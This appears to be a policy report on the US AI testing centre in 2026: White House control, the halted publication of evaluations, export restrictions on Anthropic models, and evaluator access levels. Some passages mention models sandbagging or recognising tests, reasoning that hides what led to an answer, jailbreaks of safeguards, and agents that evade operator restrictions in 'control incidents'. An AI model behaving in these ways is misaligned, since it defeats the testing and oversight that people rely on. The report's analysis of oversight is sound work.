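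De Mooy accepts that the government should review models with advanced cyber capabilities before release. She objects to a review that depends on officials' discretion and their relationships with companies, without published thresholds or time limits. She cites export controls as a precedent, since the government has long published technical limits, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods classified. The NSA could do the same by publishing which capabilities trigger a review. If the government delays a release without such a threshold, the developer can't tell whether the reason was a test result or politics.

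### Gold Eagle

On 14 July the White House launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) describes a platform on which AI and security companies coordinate with utilities, banks and other infrastructure operators. Engineers from industry and government confirm the vulnerabilities that AI models find in software, decide which are most urgent and fix them. The platform is also meant to keep organisations from duplicating work on the same flaw.

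The Commerce Department as a whole seems to have had no leading part in Gold Eagle. The White House's announcement, reposted on EIN Presswire as *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*, credits the Treasury, Homeland Security and the Defense Department, and a law firm's analysis in National Law Review, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, names the same three. NDTV reported that the centre was "notably absent" although the Commerce Department took part, but the department's participation is doubtful.

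The centre's absence is weak evidence that the White House had lost interest in it. The June order had already assigned the clearinghouse to other agencies. Gold Eagle repairs software, while the centre tests models, and a centre with about 30 technical staff could not have taken on a national repair service without giving up evaluations. National Law Review notes that Gold Eagle does not change the order's separate process for assessing frontier models.

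Still, the centre may be missing useful evidence. The people who run Gold Eagle can see which flaws AI models find in software that banks and utilities use, whereas evaluators mostly rely on artificial tasks. Regular access to that information would help the centre judge whether its tests are realistic.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Five days later, after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies that week, he announced a Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*).

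The Super Intelligence Force coordinates the government's efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. Its head is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies. Hindustan Times listed three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. None of the six works for the Commerce Department.

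The Force reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, so it far outranks the centre. Trump also gave it the job of coordinating the government's engagement with AI companies, which overlaps with the centre's duty to be industry's main contact in government for testing. A chief executive who can speak to Clayton has less reason to deal with the head of a small unit in NIST, even if the centre's duties stay the same.

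The Force could also help the centre, because the Force's leaders are not model testers and will need technical advice. Kupor's office oversees federal hiring, so he might be able to speed up recruitment, though only Congress can raise the pay ceiling much.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and Michael frames model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion. He believes this pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Ferguson's place in the Force partly addresses his concern, since the Federal Trade Commission enforces consumer protection law. But the June order deals only with cyber capabilities, and the agencies that lead it have little to do with civil rights.

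### The reported move to the White House

The evidence that the centre itself is moving closer to the President comes from unnamed officials. On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director. According to CNA, its source was a White House official. The official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leadership closer to White House decisions on AI. A senior Commerce official said that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to co-manage the centre.

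On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked officials at the centre to report informally to one of its own offices. The AP cited two former government officials, who wanted to protect current staff from repercussions. It did not say which office or whether the three officials had moved, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

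The two reports probably have different sources, since one cites serving officials and the other former ones. Both say the White House has gained more say over the centre, so this is fairly likely to be true. They do not establish that anyone has changed jobs. The word "informally" suggests that staff still belonged to the Commerce Department a month after the plan became public.

An informal arrangement leaves the staff with two bosses and no written rule about whose request comes first. For example, Kratsios might want an urgent test of a Chinese model when Raman has promised the same engineers to an American developer. With a formal transfer, Congress would at least know whom to question about a decision.

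The plan has become less certain since then because Cairncross has lost his job. *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026) reported that a White House official confirmed his departure and that the administration named Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as acting director. On 23 November, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Clayton would run the office while Davies seeks Senate confirmation.

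If the plan survives in its original form, the three officials would now report to Kratsios and to the head of US intelligence. Clayton's new role also affects the June order, which requires the NSA's director to consult the National Cyber Director on the threshold for covered models. Clayton oversees the NSA, so for now this consultation provides little outside scrutiny. This arrangement could last for some time, because Democrats will control the Senate from January and may be slow to confirm a Trump nominee.

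### Whether the centre's findings changed decisions

The centre's own department imposed and lifted the June restrictions on Anthropic, but it is unclear whether the centre influenced the decision to lift them. Lutnick ended the restrictions after nearly three weeks, saying that Anthropic had addressed the government's safety concerns, NDTV reported. The centre had tested Anthropic's systems before and was an obvious choice to judge whether the concerns had been addressed, but NDTV's report does not mention a test by the centre. Lutnick may have relied on the centre's work, the NSA's work or the company's assurances.

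The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of a new model that summer. Gold describes the government's approach to new models as "seemingly haphazard" and, like NDTV, mentions no finding by the centre. We can infer little from that omission about what happened in private, because most of the centre's evaluations are for officials only, and a minister who delays a release because of a classified or confidential result will seldom explain the decision in public.

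The centre published assessments of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which makes its work on Chinese models easier to follow. By July the administration was exploring ways to restrict Chinese open models, according to an Axios report cited by NDTV. The assessments could have provided part of the case for restrictions, but commercial rivalry explains the idea equally well. The debate had intensified after another Chinese company, Moonshot, released its competitive Kimi K3 model. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued that any rules should address security risks and not shield American companies from competition. Officials who took his advice would need tests like the centre's to distinguish security concerns from commercial ones.

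The centre's best-documented influence is on AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic improved the security of their systems in 2025 after working with the centre, which then had no permanent director and no reported link to the White House. The engineers who found the flaws worked with engineers who could fix them, so they didn't need a cabinet member's attention. Working this way is much less useful when a company resists a fix because it would delay a profitable release.

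In November the White House said that Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The council can draw on the centre's work, but Trump did not ask the government's own model testers to write the report. This is some evidence that the centre still lacks influence at the top of government.

### The argument for closeness

Supporters of a closer relationship can point to a coordination problem. At least six agencies and White House offices share responsibility for the June order's work on frontier models, and the centre's results are of little use if they arrive after these bodies have decided. Evaluators who know about a coming decision can test the capability that matters for it and explain the uncertainty in a result directly, before someone shortens it to one sentence for a briefing.

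The events of 2026 offer only limited support for this argument. In about April, Lutnick reportedly invited Kratsios, the science adviser, and Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage the centre. The order that Trump signed some weeks later provides for consultation with both officials but does not name the centre. Either the two men did not take up the invitation seriously, or having them as managers was not enough to win the centre a formal role. The inconsistent treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI also came from the White House and the Commerce Secretary, so moving three evaluators probably would not have prevented it.

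Others hope the centre will become more prominent, but it hasn't yet. The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre had kept a low profile on safety testing even as companies disclosed their models' part in cyberattacks. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role government testing still plays if the largest developers are also encouraged to set up their own evaluations or hire outside firms. If the White House sent developers to the centre first, that would answer his question. But the reported arrangement is only weeks old, and it would be unfair to expect much from it yet.

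Closeness to Kratsios might also bring the centre money, because he has access to the President and his support could help when the White House writes its budget. But the administration drew up its $27 million request while the centre was firmly inside NIST, before Lutnick's reported invitation, and only Congress can grant the money.

The change of control in Congress makes the effect harder to predict. Democrats have accused the administration of being slow to explain recent technology outages and at times too deferential to tech companies, according to Hindustan Times. They may hesitate to give more money to a centre they regard as part of Trump's White House. They might instead fund it generously to get an independent view of the same companies. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, has already supported giving it $100 million a year.

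### The argument for distance

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a result. The centre stopped publishing its assessments in June, when it was still formally part of NIST and months before the reported request for informal reporting. Being part of NIST did not keep the assessments public, so staying there would not be enough to protect them in future.

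Some muting might be an acceptable price if officials paid much more attention to the findings that remained. A simple formula shows how the two effects interact:

findings acted on = serious findings × share that reach officials intact × share of those that officials act on

Suppose a centre makes ten serious findings a year. If it is distant from officials, it reports all ten accurately and they act on 20% of them, which is two. If being closer raises that share to 50%, officials will still act on two findings when only four reach them intact. The closer centre therefore does better as long as more than 40% of its findings reach officials intact.

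These percentages are invented, and the formula overstates the value of closeness. A White House that wants to protect a company has most reason to suppress the worst findings, so the ones that disappear won't be a random sample. Officials who suspect that staff have softened some reports will also trust the rest less. And the formula counts only government decisions, although developers, foreign centres and members of Congress use the findings too.

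Outside trust is hard to measure. OpenAI submitted Astra after the White House had taken a larger role in reviewing models, so greater political involvement did not drive it away. Altman's praise for the process is weaker evidence, since he runs a company whose releases the government can obstruct. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, has urged the White House to publish the framework. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more generally that people should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs purely on faith in institutions. People would need a good deal of that faith to accept a favourable finding from the President's own staff, especially if they did not vote for him.

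The critics' best-supported concern is the danger of tying the centre to one administration. Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, Trump's first two senior advisers on AI in this term, stepped down in 2026. Stephen Miller has replaced Susie Wiles as White House chief of staff, and one of his first tasks was to replace Cairncross, Hindustan Times reported. Cairncross had put the June order into practice and sometimes clashed with colleagues and industry officials over how to increase oversight of leading models.

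A new President could change much more, and could rescind Executive Order 14409 as easily as Trump rescinded Biden's order. The centre survived the last change of party as part of NIST, although with new priorities. Three officials on loan to the White House could go back to NIST in 2029. If they take permanent White House posts instead, they may leave with the President, and the centre would have to rebuild from scratch the relationships these officials had with developers.

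## Who decides what a centre may publish

If an evaluator at the US centre finds that a new model can break into a bank's network, the centre's managers, the developer, the intelligence agencies, the Commerce Department and the White House can each stop or change the finding before the public reads it.

### From test log to public report

The centre's staff decide which runs are sound, which odd results to investigate further and how much detail is safe to publish. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the share of sensitive biology questions that the Chinese model answered, but not the questions themselves. Few people would object to withholding the questions, but staff who expect trouble from their superiors may also soften a conclusion or drop a section, and outsiders will seldom find out.

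The developer usually sees the findings next, as OpenAI did with o1. An agreement could let a company correct errors, remove trade secrets or veto the report altogether. A veto would give the company control over the public record of its own product. It is unclear which of these rights the American and British agreements grant. One clue is that the GLM-5.2 report prints scores for three named American models, which the centre tested with the filters around them switched off. On ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can build attacks on the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 40.7% and GLM-5.2 21.4%. The two American companies either accepted the comparison or could not prevent it.

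Z.ai had no such opportunity, because the centre downloaded the open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers.

A result can become classified if staff combine it with intelligence about real attackers, and the cyber test under Executive Order 14409 is classified from the start. According to a summary of the order by the Office of Senator Budd, the NSA's director decides when to share those assessments with developers and researchers. Ministers can still see classified findings, but an evaluator who publishes one risks prosecution.

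NIST publishes the centre's reports on its website, so NIST or the Commerce Department can withhold a report without classifying it. The centre finished its GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July 2026 and released the findings on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). The full report gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so somebody was still editing it that day. The public record does not show who cleared the report or whether anything else changed.

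The White House can tell the centre what to do. In May 2026 the centre announced that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI, and White House officials had it remove the announcement while they completed the executive order. This account comes from a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

### The halt in June 2026

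The same article, which the Journal ran on 9 June, reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration implemented the order. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work and said the whole administration was working closely together, but did not confirm or deny the instruction. The centre continued to test models internally.

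The article's sources described a dispute over who should control model evaluation. Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over it, and some were upset because they believed the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. Nobody quoted in the article claimed that the White House wanted to hide a particular result, which is slightly reassuring about the motive, but the public still lost access to the results.

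The Associated Press's claim in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is broader than the dates in the table support. The table combines NIST's news lists with the dates on individual reports, and leaves out agreements and calls for comment.

| Date | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | Second draft of guidelines on misuse; article on hijacking AI agents | Guidance and methods |
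| September 2025 | Account of security work with OpenAI and Anthropic | US systems, but not a full evaluation |
| 30 September 2025 | Evaluation of several DeepSeek models | Chinese models |
| November 2025 (date of the tests) | Evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | Chinese model |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | Papers on the statistics of evaluations and on monitoring models after release; draft guidelines on automated evaluations | Guidance and methods |
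| 1 May 2026 | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chinese model |
| **9 June 2026** | **The Wall Street Journal reports the halt** | |
| 17 July 2026 | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Chinese model, with scores for named US models |
| 23 July 2026, updated 12 August | Joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 with UK AISI | Chinese model, with averages for unnamed US models |
| 16 October 2026 | Key practices for incidents during training and evaluation | Guidance |

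The centre published two model assessments within seven weeks of the reported halt. The White House may have made an exception for Chinese models, or relented after Senator Budd, a Republican, protested in late June. The halt was also supposed to last only while the order was being implemented, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

That explanation has become less convincing. The agencies completed the framework for reviewing frontier models at the beginning of August, but NIST's news list shows no new model assessment between the Kimi K3 assessment and mid-November. On 24 November, NIST still featured the GLM-5.2 assessment as news on the centre's page. Cairncross has since lost his job, but there is no public sign that anyone has withdrawn his instruction.

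The table contains no full evaluation of an American model, before or after June. The last such evaluations seem to be the joint tests with UK AISI in late 2024. NIST's list is incomplete. It omits CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking, so it could also omit an evaluation of an American model. But if the list is roughly right, the centre had published no evaluations of American models for about 18 months before the June instruction, so the instruction did not end them.

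Most of the centre's results were private. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but only five were on the public record: three reports on Chinese models and the two joint tests.

### What the October guidance adds

The key practices of 16 October are a joint publication with the NSA and Homeland Security's cyber agency. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten voluntary practices for what the agencies call a control incident. In such an incident, an AI agent takes significant actions without instruction and gets around its operator's restrictions. The practices include giving agents only the access they need and assuming that they will often find and exploit misconfigurations.

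The document draws partly on the centre's experience of running secure tests on frontier models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. NIST has also summarised a workshop on AI incidents that drew more than 400 participants, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports. So the centre's staff can still publish what they have learned about running tests safely. But the document contains no results for any model, so it would not help a hospital choosing between two AI systems to tell which is more dangerous.

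The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that developers should tell the centre and the NSA about control incidents and near-misses, and share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. This holds developers to a higher standard than the centre currently meets.

### Questions from Congress

The Associated Press dates the questions from Congress to August, but Budd had already written to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, on 26 June. He supported the NSA's role in cyber security and asked them to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He argued mainly that the centre's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped researchers and businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms.

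The August letter came from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China. Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to justify the block on the centre's reports and the removal of the page about its testing agreements, and gave him until 1 September to reply.

Khanna also asked about censorship. In its AI Action Plan, the White House told the centre to publish, "as appropriate", evaluations of how closely Chinese models follow the Communist Party's talking points, but the centre had reportedly stopped. The GLM-5.2 report has sections on capabilities, security and safeguards but none on censorship. This omission is harder to explain than the halt, because the administration had asked for the work and the results would probably have embarrassed a rival. The centre may have run out of time, since it finished the assessment 22 days after Z.ai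 released the model.

Lutnick does not appear to have answered in public. The Associated Press mentioned the questions in November but reported no reply. In a letter of 16 October, Zoe Lofgren complained that his department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). She wrote about the department as a whole, not the testing centre. Like Khanna, she belongs to the House minority and cannot issue a subpoena on her own.

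Defense News reported in August 2026 that the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office had removed all public reports from its website (*Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). That office is far older and better established than the AI centre, so reputation alone is weak protection against a decision to stop publishing.

### What UK AISI publishes

UK AISI regularly names the American models it tests. In a comparison reported by Digital Today, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the institute's hardest cyber tasks and Anthropic's Mythos solved 68.6%. GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, but no model completed a simulation of an industrial control system.

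Developers also publish some British findings. Transformer noted in July that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the US centre. The American testers may have found some and reported them privately. Because developers choose what these documents include, the documents are no substitute for a centre's own report.

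The UK's AI Security Institute holds some results back. Its July 2026 trends report cited internal tests from 2025, which had apparently gone unpublished for at least half a year. The institute belongs to a government department, so British ministers could stop a report much as American officials can. But an institute that publishes often would make people suspicious if it suddenly stopped.

UK AISI and CAISI were more guarded in their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) than in their own recent work. It compares the Chinese model with "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and an average of 76.2% for the American models. If these are ExploitBench scores, as the joint assessment's figure of 32%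 for Kimi K3 suggests, the American average was far above the 57.2% Mythos Preview scored in the report published six days earlier. A change in method probably explains little of the difference, because GLM-5.2's score rose only from 21.4% to 24%. The centres had most likely tested stronger models, and the developers may have asked them not to publish the names.

### Reasons for secrecy and what it costs

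A centre should usually edit dangerous details out of a report rather than suppress the whole report. Four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing Kimi K3's weights, the centres announced that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Criminals could read the announcement, but they could also have found this out by trying the model, and companies' security teams gained a few days to prepare. If a centre finds a working method for getting past a closed model's safeguards, however, it should keep the method private until the developer has fixed the fault.

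Commercial secrecy matters most before a model's release, when even the model's existence may be confidential. After release, customers can measure much of what the centre measured. Centres also worry about losing access, since a developer that dislikes a report can decline to share its next model. UK AISI has published unflattering comparisons and found flaws in later models from the same companies, which suggests that this risk is manageable, at least for a centre with its standing.

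When a centre withholds its results, however, customers lose an outside check on developers' claims. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The US centre publicly reported that the model was significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test, which Z.ai could not have used in training.

Publication also exposes the centre's own methods. The GLM-5.2 report states that the model's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt supplied by Z.ai, so readers can judge whether the comparison was fair. Even a full report has limits. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that an agent can reach the right final answer after a huge mistake along the way, which only a record of every step would reveal.

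Secrecy probably harms recruitment too. Engineers on two-year appointments need work they can show their next employer, and academics need papers. A ban on publishing results would remove one of the few advantages that offset the centre's low pay and weak job security.

The public may also go without a warning or an explanation. Transformer reported that the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department restricted it in June. If the centre had published even a short statement of its findings, outsiders could have judged whether the restrictions had a technical basis.

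### Between full publication and silence

A centre can publish averages, as in the Kimi K3 assessment, but they hide differences between models. The unnamed American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack. Two models could produce that average if both reached about that point, or if one finished every time and the other stopped at step 25. A company deciding which model to trust with its network would want to know each one's result.

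Delaying a report does less harm than withholding it. The o1 report came out 13 days after the model, and the GLM-5.2 assessment came out 31 days after. A fixed wait of a month or two after release would protect most trade secrets and give developers time to repair faults. The end date should be set in advance. The June pause was instead tied to when an order was implemented, so officials could decide when it ended.

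In confidential briefings, legislators could see classified results and check whether a public summary is honest. But the briefings can't be used to warn hospitals or banks, and they depend on the department responding to legislators' requests. Lofgren went two years without a reply, which suggests that legislators would often have to ask about evaluations they had never heard of. With a public list of completed evaluations, giving the date of each and the office that withheld the report, they would at least know what to ask for. The centre could leave an unreleased model off the list until it was on the market.

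## How centres get access to unreleased models

Under a voluntary agreement, the developer decides when a centre gets a model and how closely the centre can examine it. Even a complete public list of evaluations would cover only the models that developers let a centre test.

### Levels of access

The table lists the main levels of access from the shallowest to the deepest.

| Level | What the evaluators get | What they can establish |
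|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The website or paid connection that any customer can use | What an ordinary user or attacker can get the released model to do |
| Early interface | A similar connection before release | The same, while the developer can still change the model or postpone the launch |
| Safeguards-off access | A version without its refusals or misuse filters | What the model is able to do, and how much the safeguards hold back |
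| Visible reasoning | The text in which the model works through a problem before answering | Whether it recognised the test, cheated or gave up on purpose |
| Internal documents | The developer's test results, training records and security plans | Whether the model saw the test tasks in training, and how the company would notice misuse |
| Model weights | The numbers that determine the model's behaviour, on the centre's own computers | How the model behaves after retraining, and what happens inside it |

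Access to a model without its safeguards matters most when evaluators test its capabilities. Suppose they give a model 100 tasks in building cyber attacks. Through the public interface, it refuses 95 and fails the other five, so it scores zero. With its safeguards off, it solves 60. The evaluators now know that only the safeguards keep attackers from using those abilities. If the model had still solved none, a way around the safeguards would matter much less.

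A model's visible reasoning helps to explain its score, but developers often show customers only a summary. If a model writes that it is probably in a test and then abandons a task, evaluators have reason to doubt that the failure reflects its ability. Reasoning that looks innocent is weaker evidence, because a model can leave out what led to its answer.

Sharing a model's weights is the riskiest form of access for a developer, because anyone who steals them can keep the model for good. Most tests of dangerous capabilities don't need them. Weights are mainly useful for measuring how easily someone could remove the model's safeguards by retraining it, and for studying its internal workings. The US centre can do both with DeepSeek V4 Pro, because anyone can download it, but perhaps not with a closed model from an American company that has signed an agreement. But the centre does not get DeepSeek's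 internal documents.

Developers have sometimes given governments extensive access. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given government researchers systems at several stages of development, configurations that the public never sees and internal security information, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The researchers also worked with early safeguards and with data from classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, and Anthropic changed its defences in response to their findings. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers "frequently" give the US centre models with reduced or removed safeguards, which implies that they don't always do so.

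### The American agreements

The US centre signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It announced the next three, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, on 5 May 2026. A spokesperson said the two older partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The agreements allow tests in classified environments, so specialists from other agencies can compare a model's abilities with secret information about attackers.

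Tom's Hardware concluded that every major American frontier laboratory now takes part. Meta, however, is not among the five.

The centre also has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit, according to NIST. OpenMined develops software that lets outsiders run approved computations on data or models that the owner keeps. These tools could one day give evaluators some of the benefits of holding a model's weights without the risk of theft.

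In its announcement of 5 May, NIST mentioned evaluations before release, assessments after release and other research, then gave a total of more than 40 "such evaluations", including some of models that were still unreleased. People sometimes read this total as a count of tests before release, which the announcement doesn't support. NIST didn't give the number of unreleased models, and nobody outside the government can check the total because there is no public list.

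If the centre began counting with the first agreements, 40 evaluations in about 20 months would be two a month. That is fast for a small team, but a two-day automated test and a month of expert work might each count as one evaluation.

### Why developers agree

Developers get skilled testing in return for access. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said the centre's technical, scientific and national security expertise complements the company's own tests, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. UK AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Xander Davies of AISI's misuse red team said companies try to fix the problems and report back, and that they "actually strengthen their system with us".

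Developers can't buy some of this help from private firms, because those firms don't see secret intelligence. If officials tell a developer which step in building a weapon a particular group has failed to master, the developer can focus its safeguards on that step.

Reputation probably matters as well. A developer can tell banks and hospitals that government specialists examined its model, even though the centres warn against treating a test as a certificate of safety. Refusing also becomes harder to explain once several large companies have signed.

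Developers may also agree to testing because they fear the government will make it compulsory. The May agreements came a day after reports that the administration was considering clearance of new models before release. Those reports can't fully explain the agreements, because lawyers could hardly have negotiated three of them in a day, and News Ghana links them to a pledge the administration made the previous July. The threat of compulsory testing could still have sped up the final signatures.

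The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine raised the concern that officials could use the voluntary reviews under Executive Order 14409 of 2 June to impose "soft mandates" or obtain concessions from developers. Ten days later, the government showed that it could also impose binding requirements.

### The restrictions of June 2026

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model, to a smaller group of organisations.

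In a letter Anthropic received on Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export-control powers to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The directive could apply to people in the United States because export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's country.

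The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes a broader justification about "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security.

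GovCon Wire reported that Anthropic switched the two models off for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown that night. A speaker in the House of Lords complained that Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes to act, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) pointed out that the ban also covered foreign staff at other American companies and people defending allied countries against cyber attacks.

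The government eased the restrictions in two steps. In late June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for organisations that officials had approved. On 30 June, 18 days after the letter, it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available to customers again the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

Lutnick's announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited an evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the risks that a product reaches people who shouldn't have it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls within the Commerce Department, did the evaluation. The quoted passage does not mention the testing centre.

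The government treated OpenAI more gently in the same weeks. OpenAI had been showing it GPT-5.6 for about a month when two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the science office, asked the company to limit the release to partners the government approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

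OpenAI complied on 26 June, giving about 20 companies access, all with government approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company linked the limited release to the order of 2 June, although the agencies had not yet written the review framework it called for. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI judged the model to be below its "critical" level for cyber capabilities. The model had found the beginnings of attacks on Firefox and Chrome but had not produced a working attack.

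The White House cleared the full launch of OpenAI's model after technical tests and talks with the company's executives, according to an Axios report cited in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). OpenAI scheduled the launch for 9 July, 13 days after the limited release.

A White House official later denied that the administration approves releases. "Decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies," the official said, as quoted by Quartz (2026). That is correct about the order but hard to reconcile with a list of customers that needed official approval. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, citing CNBC's unnamed sources, reported that the government had also begun to approve the partners who get the companies' most powerful cyber models.

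### More access, but perhaps less candour

The directive came from the US centre's parent department, and on paper the centre gained from the episode. Anthropic promised government partners more access to models before release, with help from its technical staff, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks (methods of getting past a model's safeguards). It made these commitments in negotiations to end the restrictions, so it had a strong reason to be generous.

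This kind of pressure works best for getting things that officials know exist, such as a finished model or a report on its tests. Officials can't easily demand to be told about an engineer's suspicion that a filter is weak, or an odd result from a run that nobody wrote up. Developers share those things in regular conversations when they expect help fixing the fault.

If a developer finds a jailbreak a week before launch and tells the centre, skilled people may help repair the safeguards. But the directive followed a report of a jailbreak, so the developer could also lose its foreign customers by disclosing one. It could reasonably decide to fix the fault before telling the centre, or to describe it vaguely. The promise of quick notice makes this less tempting, but someone at the company still has to judge which jailbreaks are serious.

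Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. A scale that the government accepted could help, because developers would know roughly which findings might lead to restrictions. No such guide existed in June. The unexplained letter probably discouraged candour more than the existence of export controls did, which had applied to other technology for decades.

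The evidence so far points to more access and does not show a loss of candour, though such a loss would be very hard to see from outside. Anthropic shared unfinished systems and security information with governments in 2025, long before the directive, which suggests that deep access does not require coercion. Testing by the US centre evidently did not protect the company from a shutdown, so other developers have less reason to expect a reward for cooperating early.

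### UK AISI's access record

UK AISI has no legal right to any model, but until September 2026 it had a strong record of getting access. It tested o1 with the US centre, and Google DeepMind gave it Gemini 3 before release, according to a parliamentary question in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In April 2026 it published results for the preview version of Anthropic's Mythos, the first model to finish the institute's 32-step network attack. A minister told the Lords in June that the institute was one of a handful of organisations that had both Mythos and Fable before release.

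The full record of access is secret. In January, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was asked about access to recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. He replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on tests.

Anthropic made the first known refusal on 1 September, when it launched Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access. It gave access to comparable American organisations, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist. Two days later OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, which the institute had tested beforehand, so the problem then seemed limited to one company.

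On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An American official gave as the reason that the developers are American companies, and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

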